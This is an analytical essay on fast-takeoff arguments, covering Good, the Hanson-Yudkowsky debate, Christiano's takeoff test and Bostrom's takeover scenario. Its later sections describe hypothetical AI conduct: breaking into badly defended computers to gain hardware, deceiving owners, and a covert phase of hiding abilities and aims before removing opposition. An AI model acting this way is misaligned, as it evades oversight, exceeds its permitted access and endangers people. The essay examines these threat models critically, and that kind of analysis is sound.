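# Fast takeoff arguments and the disputed path from a weak AI to overwhelming power

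## What a fast takeoff is and which steps are in dispute

A takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff is short enough that society has little time to respond; some writers mean days, others months or a year. People who expect a fast takeoff usually also believe that an AI with modest ability at the start could overpower humanity by the end. Critics reply that nobody has explained the steps in between, and that the resulting AI is described as having implausible, godlike powers.

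### Good's argument of 1965

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concludes that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge kept this proviso when he reproduced the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

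The first steps of Good's argument are nearly true by definition. The first doubtful step is his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. As the philosopher Toby Ord observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the explosion depends on a repetition that Good leaves implicit, in which the first machine designs a second, the second designs a third, and so on. Good doesn't say in the passage how long each round takes or how much ability it adds. Suppose the first round raises ability by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine would then design a better one, forever, but the total improvement would never reach 22%.

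How far the process could go is a separate matter, and Good had considered it three years before. Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) allows for a "ceiling" to machine intelligence, though Good thought it "odds on" that there is none. The essay also has the nearest thing to a speed. Medicine and other pressing problems would make "giant strides every month", and a note explains "explosive" as far faster than anything before in any science. (Good's guess for the date was 1978.)

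Good is almost unconcerned about machines gaining power. He expected them to offer political and economic advice, which people would follow provided it was sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". Robots would take their orders from people. If an American and a Russian machine met, they would presumably decide to connect themselves into one, which Good saw as a possible route to world government. No machine seizes power in his account. In the 1965 argument, he also doesn't explain how a weaker machine would become ultraintelligent, since he starts with one already far more intelligent than any human.

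### Terms, and AI in December 2026

Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. Ord uses the term broadly, to include cases in which humans still do almost all the work and cases in which the gains soon taper off. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which progress keeps speeding up. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all intellectual tasks, which is roughly what Good had in mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to allow complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. None of these guarantees the next. For example, the gains from self-improvement may taper off before there is an intelligence explosion, and a superintelligence has no decisive strategic advantage if others are equally capable.

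The "weak AI" at the start of a fast takeoff is weak only compared with the AI at the end, and the phrase does not describe AI in December 2026. The strongest public models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. Ord lists earlier examples of AI contributing to AI research: it found better training algorithms for neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. That AI can contribute is no longer in doubt, but people still dispute what follows from its contribution.

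### Speed and discontinuity

Progress is discontinuous when it jumps well above the earlier trend, but it can be fast without such a jump. Two hypothetical measures of AI ability, both starting at 100, show the difference. One grows smoothly, by 10% in the first month, and its growth rate doubles every month after that. The other grows by 1% a month, except in the third month, when a single breakthrough doubles it.

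| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve | 100 | 110 | 132 | 185 | 333 | 865 | 3,632 |
| Jumping curve | 100 | 101 | 102 | 204 | 206 | 208 | 210 |

The jumping curve makes nearly six years of ordinary progress in one month and then slows down again, so it has a discontinuity but no takeoff. The smooth curve rises 36-fold in half a year while following the same rule throughout. Someone who had watched it from early on could in principle have predicted the rise, but would have had little time to act on the prediction.

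*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that technology mostly improves smoothly. Guns began as worse weapons than crossbows and overtook them through many small inventions. Powered flight came suddenly, largely because so few people were working on it. Nuclear weapons came suddenly because a chain reaction does not occur at all until many separate breakthroughs are in place. Many people are working on AI, so anyone who predicts a jump has to argue that intelligence has a similar threshold.

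Recursive self-improvement does not supply that argument by itself. An AI that speeds up research a little will ordinarily come before one that speeds it up enormously, so the acceleration will begin well below human level. A jump requires a threshold below which self-improvement dies out and above which it sustains itself. The essay is right, despite I. J. Good's argument, that this threshold needs its own evidence.

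Rapid progress is worrying even without a sudden jump in ability. Ord gives several reasons: AI abilities may advance faster than safety research and public understanding, society loses the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do, and the leader's advantage over its rivals grows. The smooth curve illustrates the last of these. A rival that stays one month behind is slightly under 10% less capable than the leader at the end of the first month (100 against 110), but by the sixth month the leader is more than four times as capable.

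### The five steps

Five steps separate a modest AI from a decisive strategic advantage.

1. AI does AI research. The believer must show that AI can do the whole job, including the choice of which experiments are worth running. Critics suspect that a small part which still needs people will hold up all the rest.
2. The loop speeds up. Each round has to make the next one bigger or quicker, a condition that growth equations can make exact. Against this, critics expect ideas to get harder to find and a limited supply of chips to slow down the experiments, however many AI researchers there are.
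3. The gains carry over to other abilities. An AI that excels at improving AI must also come to excel at such things as strategy, persuasion and engineering. Sceptics point out that code and mathematics offer quick, cheap tests of success, which most human affairs do not.
4. Abilities become material power. Somebody has to describe how cleverness in a data centre turns into money, factories, weapons or obedient people, and how long that takes. Critics doubt that thinking can replace the months and years that laboratory work and construction need.
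5. Opposition fails. The AI must defeat or evade governments, companies and other AI systems, all of which have had whatever warning the earlier steps gave. Critics doubt that any one system will be so far ahead, when its rivals are close behind and its opponents have AI of their own.

If each of the five steps has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has about a 33% chance. At 95% each, it has about a 77% chance. These figures cover only one route to AI gaining overwhelming power. People might also hand power to AI systems gradually, without an intelligence explosion, so refuting a step in this chain would not show that AI is safe.

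### Three complaints

Critics of the chain make different objections, and an answer to one may not answer another. Some say that a step is false. The philosopher David Thorstad, for example, disputes the second step. He criticizes David Chalmers's version of Good's argument, in *The Singularity*, which relies on gains in intelligence bringing proportional gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's critique presents evidence from hardware. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet computers have not become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential improvement in hardware produced only linear gains in performance.

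This is evidence of diminishing returns, but it has two weaknesses. First, whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. Chess strength is usually measured in rating points, and each equal step in rating multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. Second, the figures are about hardware, whereas many people who expect a fast takeoff now base their case on better algorithms.

History does not settle the dispute either. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces much of it to different assumptions about how technology changes over the long run. The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees exponential growth, while the forecaster Theodore Modis sees the middle of an S-curve that will flatten. The two curves look alike until then. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%. People who expect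 exponential growth also have contrary evidence to explain, including an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

Other critics say that a step is unexplained. This is a weaker charge than saying the step is false, since an unexplained step may well be true, but it is also harder to rebut. The critic doesn't have to prove that an AI could never turn its abilities into factories or armies, only point out that the argument goes from an AI thinking to an AI ruling without explaining how. Answering this charge requires a mechanism and some idea of how long it would take, and repeating how clever the AI would be provides neither.

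The remaining objection is to the level of power the AI is supposed to reach. If the AI can eventually do anything, it is close to omnipotent, and philosophers have long disputed whether omnipotence makes sense. A proponent of fast takeoff can reply that conquest requires only more power than the opposition has. This reply works if the rest of the argument doesn't implicitly assume that nothing is difficult for the AI.

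### Where people part

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) tried to locate the disagreements by using language models to analyze 463 transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. Two models, working separately, broke each guest's remarks on AI into chains of premises leading to a conclusion, and a third model compared and merged the results. This produced 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and effects. Of the 82 about human extinction, 26 were optimistic, 43 pessimistic and 13 neutral.

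Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one makes 1,118 pairs, and the models found a genuine disagreement in 1,072 of them. For each pair, they then looked for the root, meaning the earliest clash of premises that doesn't depend on an earlier one. A causal premise gives a cause and its effect, while a forecast states what will happen without giving a cause. The table compares how often each type of premise was at the root with the frequency expected from its share of the premises in each pair. The last column comes from a larger version of the analysis, with 7,477 pairs.

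| Type of premise | Root of disagreement, 1,072 pairs | Expected from the mix of premises | Root of disagreement, 7,477 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 36.85% | 27.95% | 40.15% |
| Forecast | 26.68% | 15.11% | 25.71% |
| Factual | 18.84% | 38.13% | 19.03% |
| Definitional | 17.26% | 3.68% | 3.99% |
| Moral | 1.23% | 15.13% | 11.12% |

In both versions, people disagree mainly about what causes what and about bare predictions. In the first, moral values almost never divide the two sides. That finding is weaker in the larger version, where the moral share is nine times as high and the definitional share is three quarters lower. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 1,072 pairs come from only 69 conclusions, each of which appears dozens of times.

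The types of disagreement are also hard to tell apart. In one pair, Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, thinks extinction scenarios are implausible, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks catastrophe is likely. The models traced the disagreement to LeCun's premise that design can control how AI behaves and Yampolskiy's premise that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. They classified this disagreement as "factual", though both premises concern machines that do not yet exist.

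In nearly 96% of the chains, the models had to supply at least one premise that the guest never stated, and about half of all causal premises were unstated. Pessimists left slightly less unsaid than neutral speakers did. So the complaint about unexplained steps applies to almost everyone, including the critics.

The arguments in the larger version are mostly about the first two of the five steps or the last one. Ten speakers saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which is a doubt about the first two steps. Others doubted the fifth step, relying on human oversight or on rival AIs that keep one another in check. Few arguments address the fourth step. In one chain, AI depends on human infrastructure and dies out with it. In another, the Earth has too little energy and material for a runaway AI.

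The pessimists skip the fourth step too. In their most common chain, which Truong and colleagues drew from 12 speakers, an AI becomes vastly more capable, has goals that do not fit human welfare, seeks resources, and then overrides or displaces humanity. The chain doesn't explain how the AI gets the resources. Language models condensed these chains and may have removed some of the detail, but Yampolskiy's chain, which they left at 31 premises, has the same gap. Many of its premises are about why nobody could control a superintelligence, but none explain how the machine would get the means to destroy anyone.

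## Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano on a single AI that outgrows the world

Good left open how long each round of self-improvement would take and where it would happen. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave definite answers: weeks or hours, and inside a single AI. He was writing on a blog that he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, who disagreed, and the two argued about it for months. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collect the posts, along with a transcript of a live debate in 2011. ("Foom" is meant to be the sound of an AI taking off.)

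Yudkowsky's scenario begins with a "seed AI", a term he coined in 1998 for an AI that can start designing better AIs. By 2011 he was picturing "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team combines a few deep insights of its own with published ones to build an AI that can reprogram itself. The AI then improves without the team's help until it is far cleverer than anything else in the world. It can quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop, probably including molecular machines.

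Yudkowsky noted that most people who objected to this scenario objected to its speed, whereas Hanson objected to the idea that it would happen in one place. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, which is misleading. Hanson thought past growth suggested that the world economy might come to double every month or so, which would mean growing about 4,000-fold in a year. He doubted only that one project could leave everyone else behind. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the same book, Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%.

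### From ape to human

Yudkowsky argues from biology that small changes to a brain can have enormous effects. Chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times, yet only humans have science and cities. Evolution produced this difference by blind trial and error, and the last stretch to human intelligence took no longer than earlier ones. Yudkowsky infers that the search for better brains doesn't have diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. A designer who understands brains should do better than evolution did.

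*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) adds the possibility of a threshold, where a mind becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". Yudkowsky says there is only weak evidence for this. Humans and chimpanzees diverged long enough ago to accumulate many changes, and the decisive one may have been a change in motivation, such as greater curiosity, which programmers could give an AI early on.

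Hanson instead attributes human success to culture. Language let our ancestors pass on what they had learned, and free hands gave them more uses for it. Culture brings little benefit until there is enough of it to build on, so it could produce a sudden change without a much better brain design. This explanation is awkward for both sides. An AI that can read gets thousands of years of human culture at once, so it starts beyond the threshold that held chimpanzees back, but for the same reason we shouldn't expect crossing that threshold to give it a second jump.

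*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out a further problem with the comparison. Evolution was selecting for fitness and raised intelligence only indirectly, mostly through social competition. When it briefly selected for intelligence itself, intelligence grew fast. The apparent jump may therefore come from a change in what evolution was selecting for. AI companies want intelligence from the beginning, so an AI one step short of human level would be much more useful to them than a chimpanzee. The ape-to-human case shows that a modest change in design can matter enormously, but it is poor evidence that the change will come all at once.

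### Improvements that feed back on the improver

For the last ten thousand years, people have improved their tools, methods and knowledge with roughly the same brains. An AI could also improve its own thinking. In Yudkowsky's example, somebody asks an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, except that the AI itself uses the old method. After solving it, the AI can adopt the new method and be better at solving the next problem.

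He compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If you spend the interest every year, your total receipts *y* grow in a straight line:

*y* = *mt*

where *m* is the yearly interest and *t* is the number of years. If you buy more bonds with it instead, the growth depends on how much you already have:

d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and so *y* = e^(*mt*), starting from 1.

Human knowledge has grown roughly exponentially, or a little faster, while human brains have stayed the same. Yudkowsky argues that it would be odd for knowledge to grow along the same curve if brains improved too.

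Yudkowsky predicts that a self-improving AI will either stall or improve explosively. In a nuclear reactor, the reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.9994 more, and grows if it leads to 1.0006 more. Likewise, an AI may make a few improvements and then stall. This happened to Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It improved some of its own rules of thumb and used the better rules to find a few more improvements, but then it stopped making progress. A gentle takeoff would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a narrow "keyhole" that he thinks reality is unlikely to pass through.

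Readers of *Hard Takeoff* challenged the weak point in its argument, the claim that a gentle takeoff has to pass through a narrow keyhole. One said that *m* can have any value, so the equation contains no keyhole. If *m* is 3% a year, *y* doubles every 23 years, and if *m* is 3% an hour, it doubles every 23 hours. Another asked how Yudkowsky could know that a gentle takeoff is improbable when he says that nobody can calculate a takeoff's course. Yudkowsky answered that you can see that the keyhole is small without knowing the AI's path, because humans would call only a narrow range of speeds gradual and an AI could be far slower or far faster.

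That would be a good answer if we knew nothing about the speed. But as one reader replied, a takeoff starts at a human pace, because people do all of the early work on the AI and it depends on the human economy for its parts. The takeoff has to accelerate from there, and the argument leaves open how quickly.

An AI can also be better than people at designing AI without making each advance come sooner than the last. A commenter called antigonus gave an example under *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (lukeprog, 2011). Suppose people need ten years to build an AI slightly cleverer than themselves. The next improvement would take people thirty years, but the new AI can make it in twelve. The second round is slower than the first, even though the AI is much better than people at designing AI. For an explosion, the AI's advantage has to grow faster than the problems get harder.

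### Unused hardware

Yudkowsky's third reason is that the world has far more computing power than a young AI would use. He imagines an AI running on a thousand processors, with planned improvements that would take fifty years. It then rents computers or breaks into badly defended ones across the internet, which gives it 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times as fast, the improvements take five years instead of fifty. Every later improvement also runs on the extra machines, which might be enough to turn a stalling process into an explosive one.

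He suspects there is also a subtler reserve in the speed of processors. A processor runs through about two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times. We don't know how to use that speed well for thinking, so the first person to find out might get an AI that thinks much faster than a human on existing machines. An AI might also spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas evolution needed about five million years to make our ancestors' brains five times as large.

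In the example, though, the extra hardware only brings the AI down to five years, so the feedback has to cut the time from years to weeks. The example also works only if the AI starts with a small share of the world's computers.

### Hanson's case

Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company called UberTool pitching to an investor. The company says it has a set of tools that are good for improving one another, and that it will keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

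The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools for building better tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, many years before most people had heard of them. But the tools did not make the team remarkably productive, even at making tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. If a head start on a powerful, self-improving technology were enough, the team should have raced ahead. Hanson's explanation is that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the comparison absurd because Engelbart's tools did not redesign their users' brains.

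Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about this because they disagree about what intelligence is. Hanson thinks it is like the quality of a city, in that New York is better than other cities because of thousands of little things rather than any single one. Yudkowsky thinks it is like a car, a machine with a particular design that does a particular job. If Hanson is right, no single discovery would put one team far ahead.

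Hanson also thought that most of what makes a mind useful is what it knows, and that its architecture, or basic design, matters less. He could cite Lenat, who decided after Eurisko that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little, and began Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson found this reasonable. Yudkowsky said that Cyc's knowledge was almost all fake, because being able to repeat sentences about Paris doesn't mean a computer knows anything about Paris.

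Hanson also argues from history. The growth of the human world has sped up suddenly three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The first humans displaced their rivals, but farming spread about half through farmers taking over land and half through their neighbours copying them. Edinburgh was among the first places to industrialize and gained something from it, but it did not take over the world. Hanson thinks the gains have been shared more widely each time because information leaks more easily. Yudkowsky replied that two AIs with different designs would store what they learn in incompatible forms, so an improvement to one would be of little use to the other.

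Hanson and Yudkowsky also differed over how much the AI would improve. Hanson put it at more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, or a doubling every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky said he hadn't meant that. In his account, people would first spend some years pushing the AI to a critical point, and it would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had molecular machines. He also said that a two-year takeoff would serve his argument just as well as a one-week takeoff. These corrections make the story more believable, but they also mean that much of the improvement happens while people are doing the work and can see the results.

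### Why nobody stops it

Hanson found the AI's early rise the least plausible part of Yudkowsky's story. As Hanson summarized it, the AI goes from too stupid to attract attention to too clever to stop in less than a week. A week is much shorter than one team's usual lead over another, and shorter than the time rivals and governments need to react. Hanson also asked why the AI's creators couldn't slow it down as it approached human level and find out what its goals were.

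Hanson returned to this point in later arguments. A superintelligent AI might well be able to deceive its owners, he argued, but it becomes superintelligent only at the end, so that ability can't explain why they failed to notice or control its earlier growth. He expects companies to test their AI systems and watch them closely, as they do with other products they depend on.

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that this is too generous to companies. Developers don't know what a model will be able to do before they train it, and they may not find out until some time after. Testing is patchy even for ordinary software. The Heartbleed bug sat for about two years in encryption software that much of the internet relied on. And developers who notice their AI rapidly improving may not want to stop it, since that is what they were hoping for.

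The last of these points is the strongest, because it doesn't require anybody to be careless. The comparison with Heartbleed is weaker, because a bug can sit unnoticed, doing nothing until somebody exploits it, whereas a growing AI uses processors that somebody is paying for. In any case, the reply helps Yudkowsky only if his claim about speed is right. If the AI can outgrow the world in three weeks, it is fatal for its owners to miss what it is doing for that long, but if it needs three years, they will probably find out in time.

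### Christiano's test

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. He argues that this also holds for an AI that improves itself, and that the slightly worse AI would transform the world almost as much as the better one. By the time anybody has an incredibly powerful AI, therefore, their rivals will have very powerful ones.

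Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He also expected a complete eight-year doubling before the first two-year one. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. To double in four years, it would have to grow by 19% a year. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, a four-year, a two-year and a one-year doubling together take seven years and raise output eightfold. That is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's timescale of weeks. The test measures whether there will be years of obvious upheaval before the most powerful AI arrives.

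The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo checked estimates of past world output to see whether output had ever doubled without a slower doubling first. He found a near miss in the 300 years after 1300, when output doubled even though it had not doubled in the previous 1,200 years. But output had doubled in the 1,200 years up to 1200 and then declined, so the later growth was partly a recovery.

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in a long online chat in 2021. Christiano had written that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because AI would have large effects sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come further in the future. He replied to Christiano's main argument by saying that you can often look back and find a slightly worse predecessor, but it may not have mattered, because it may not have been the result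 that led a company to spend heavily on making the system bigger.

Yudkowsky also doubted that years of upheaval would do much good. Covid alarmed governments and they reacted, but they did not even discuss measures that he and his friends would have taken at once. He admitted that this had no bearing on whether the takeoff would be slow, but it does matter to anyone who finds Christiano's forecast reassuring.

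Economic output is an imperfect measure of AI progress. A comment on *Heretical Thoughts on AI* points out that AI may improve gradually without having much effect on the economy, so a small economic effect is not evidence of a sudden jump in ability. An AI might also take control before its effects show up in the statistics. In either case, Christiano's test could come out as "fast" even though the AI had improved smoothly.

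### The record up to the end of 2026

The strongest AI systems come from very large training runs that only a few companies can afford, rather than from the basement project Yudkowsky pictured. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an attempt to score the two men's predictions, says the importance of computing power was the surprise for Yudkowsky's way of thinking. That importance also changes his argument about unused hardware. A leading AI no longer starts out small compared with the world's computers, so it has less to gain by seizing more of them. But a better algorithm can now go straight onto an enormous number of chips that the AI doesn't have to steal.

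Yudkowsky sees the same history as going against Hanson. He was surprised by how simple a design could produce general ability, and he takes this to mean that the truth is even further from Hanson's view than his own position was. The record gives him some support. In 2008 he argued that an AI could not do biology research like a human without being able to learn many other jobs too, so he did not expect an economy of specialized AIs trading skills with one another. The leading models are indeed general, and the same model can write software and prove theorems. They also learned what they know from data, whereas Lenat's staff typed knowledge into Cyc.

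But Hanson was right about what AI systems would need. In 2011 he wrote that the abilities of future superintelligences would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", with architecture a minor addition. That fairly describes a model that has learned from a large part of everything people have written, although he was wrong about how AI systems would acquire the content.

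Hanson was also right that ideas spread between developers. Several companies have models of similar strength, and most of these models use versions of a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Yudkowsky was right on the narrower point that it would be easier for each AI to learn from raw data than to import what another AI had learned. This incompatibility has not stopped rivals from keeping up, but it might later. Hanson agreed in 2011 that, other things being equal, a faster rise from well below human ability to well above it makes a runaway leader more likely.

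Christiano's prediction of visible intermediate systems has held up best. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes AI as "gradually but relentlessly" getting more useful every month. AI helped a little with AI research before it helped a lot, and this help began before any system could improve itself entirely on its own.

In 2008 Yudkowsky listed outcomes that would count against his view. In one, programmers push an AI to roughly human level, then to the level of a very clever human, then a little beyond, and it keeps improving smoothly without an intelligence explosion. AI has gone a good part of the way along this path. Yudkowsky has since accepted that ordinary scaling might take AI past human level in some respects before any explosion, which he had not expected. But an explosion could still come, because AI has only recently begun to do much of AI research.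 80,000 Hours reports that in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. Its podcast host, Rob Wiblin, reviewed the evidence and found it less decisive than it looks, partly because models still struggled with messy work such as managing a real shop or café.

Christiano's test remains undecided, because world output has not yet doubled within four years, let alone within one. He expected an AI slightly short of the most powerful kind to change the world almost as much, so it is a little uncomfortable for him that AI has now solved famous mathematical problems while world output keeps growing at about its usual rate. If AI keeps improving and the economy keeps lagging, there may be no four-year doubling to serve as a warning.

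## Bostrom's takeover scenario of 2014

Yudkowsky and Hanson never agreed on how to break down the question of how fast an AI could improve itself. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, suggested this relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much the system resists improvement, and it can change as the work proceeds. A jigsaw puzzle, for example, is easy at first, with the corners and edges, then gets harder, and gets easier again when few pieces remain.

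Since Bostrom gives no units for these quantities, some value of recalcitrance will always make the two sides equal, and the relation can't be wrong. But it does separate two questions, how much good work will go into improving the AI and how hard the next improvement will be.

Bostrom defines a takeoff as starting when a machine matches an ordinary adult with modern tools and information, and ending when it vastly exceeds all of humanity combined. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, though he admits that such a rapid change has no precedent "outside myth and religion".

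### Why the next improvement might be easy

Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around human level. A single missing insight might hold AI back until everything else is in place, so that finding it takes AI straight past human level. An AI might also still have much to learn from reading. Bostrom imagines one that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at machine speed, and so masters the Library of Congress within weeks. Like Yudkowsky, he also cites unused hardware. If the AI runs on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy it thousands of times as much computing power.

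Meanwhile, effort should grow, because people will invest more in an AI that shows spectacular promise. Later the AI reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. From then on, the feedback that Yudkowsky described drives most of its improvement.

Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, was not convinced. In *Superintelligence 6* (2014), she asks why an AI that can read so fast wouldn't already have read most of the internet before reaching human level. She also doubts that cheap hardware would still be unused by then. Later developments support her on both points, because the leading models already draw heavily on human writing and on the world's chips. Bostrom had acknowledged the possibility about hardware. He wrote that the first human-level machine might need expensive supercomputers, and gave this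 as one reason not to rule out a slow takeoff.

Grace also checked whether money and attention speed up a technology, using renewable energy as her example. Government funding rose steeply around 1980, after the oil crisis, but the measures of progress she found hardly responded. This is only one case, though she picked it before she knew the result.

The crossover may also be a long way off. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, they save 0.05% of their time and make the next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast. Today's AI companies are much closer to the crossover, since AI writes most of their code, but a tool can be very useful to its makers and still contribute less than they do.

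### The curve that goes vertical at 18 months

Bostrom works through two cases. In the first, recalcitrance is a constant *k* and the AI supplies all the effort, so optimization power equals the AI's intelligence *I*:

d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, and so *I* = *A*e^(*t*/*k*)

where *A* is the intelligence it starts with. This is the same exponential growth as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a reinvested bond, and the curve never goes vertical.

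The second case starts before the crossover, with people putting in a constant effort *c* and the AI's ability doubling every 18 months. Each doubling is a bigger step than the last, so constant effort can keep this up only if improvement keeps getting easier. Recalcitrance has to fall as 1/*I*. Bostrom then adds the AI's own effort, which equals *c* at the crossover:

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) / (1/*I*) = (*c* + *I*)*I*

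A cleverer AI now gains twice over, because it puts in more effort and because each unit of effort achieves more. Counting *t* in months from the crossover, the solution is:

*I*/(*c* + *I*) = 2^(*t*/18 − 1)

The right side reaches 1 at 18 months, but the left side can reach 1 only if *I* is infinite. Before then, the AI's ability doubles in the first 7.5 months, reaches ten times its starting level after 15.5 months, and a hundred times after 17.7 months.

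The vertical line comes from assuming that recalcitrance keeps falling. We can see how much depends on this assumption by changing only what recalcitrance does after the crossover.

| Recalcitrance after the crossover | d*I*/d*t* | Ability after 18 months | Time to reach 1,000 times the starting ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* (Bostrom's case) | (*c* + *I*)*I* | Infinite | Just under 18 months |
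| Stays constant | (*c* + *I*)*c* | 3 times | About 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | (*c* + *I*)*c*²/*I* | 2.1 times | About 2,100 years |

Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance is that computing has historically improved at about this rate, counting both software and chips. But the rate implies falling recalcitrance only if effort stayed roughly constant, and Bostrom concedes in an endnote that the chip industry's spending and workforce grew. If effort had also doubled every 18 months, recalcitrance would not have fallen. He suggests that progress in software may make up the difference, but he doesn't show that it does. Researchers have since used growth models to try to measure it.

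He also labels both cases as "intended for illustration only" and says that physical limits would stop the curve before it became infinite. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a defence of the book from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stresses this and calls the equations a toy model. Bostrom's actual claim is that feedback makes a takeoff faster. This is true, but it also holds in the bottom row of the table, where the AI needs 2,100 years.

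### Six superpowers and four phases

Bostrom next considers what a superintelligence could do and names six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification (making itself smarter), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He defines them relative to everyone else's abilities. For example, an AI has the technology superpower only if it is much better at research than the rest of civilization combined, so at most one agent can have it at a time.

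This definition assumes much of the AI's victory, because an AI that couldn't get past the world's security experts wouldn't have the hacking superpower. Bostrom still needs an argument that an AI would acquire such powers. He argues that intelligence amplification leads to all the other superpowers, since an AI that is good enough at improving itself can give itself any skill it lacks, including empathy and political judgement. He doesn't say what it would practise on, or how it would find out whether its political judgement had improved.

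His takeover scenario has four phases, which cover the five steps from a modest AI to a decisive strategic advantage as follows.

| Phase | What happens | Steps | What the book leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before criticality | People build a seed AI and do most of the work of improving it, while the AI gradually takes on more | AI does AI research | How the AI learns to do the whole job |
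| Self-improvement | The AI overtakes its programmers at designing AI, improves explosively and acquires the superpowers it lacks | The loop speeds up; the gains carry over | How recalcitrance behaves; how skill at designing AI becomes skill at everything else |
| Covert preparation | The AI makes a long-term plan, hides its abilities and aims, and gathers resources and helpers | Abilities begin to become material power | How much it needs and how long this takes |
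| Open action | The AI stops hiding, removes any opposition and rearranges the world to suit its goals | Abilities become material power; opposition fails | How it builds what it needs; why every defence fails |

Bostrom gives the most detail on the first two phases, including a whole chapter on speed. For the covert phase, he lists kinds of actions the AI might take, such as making money or persuading people to act for it, and each is possible. He also stipulates that the AI won't choose "a plan so stupid" that people today could see it was bound to fail. This is a fair warning against judging the danger by film plots. But it also lets defenders of the scenario answer any flaw in a takeover plan by saying the AI would think of a better one, which doesn't show that a better one exists.

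An AI that is very good at making money might still fail to gain power from it. In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, Grace's notes on this chapter, one reader feared an AI that traded shares until it owned trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would shut down its stock markets before it let a single trader become that dominant. Even if the AI were the best trader on Earth, its wealth would depend on other people continuing to honour its claims.

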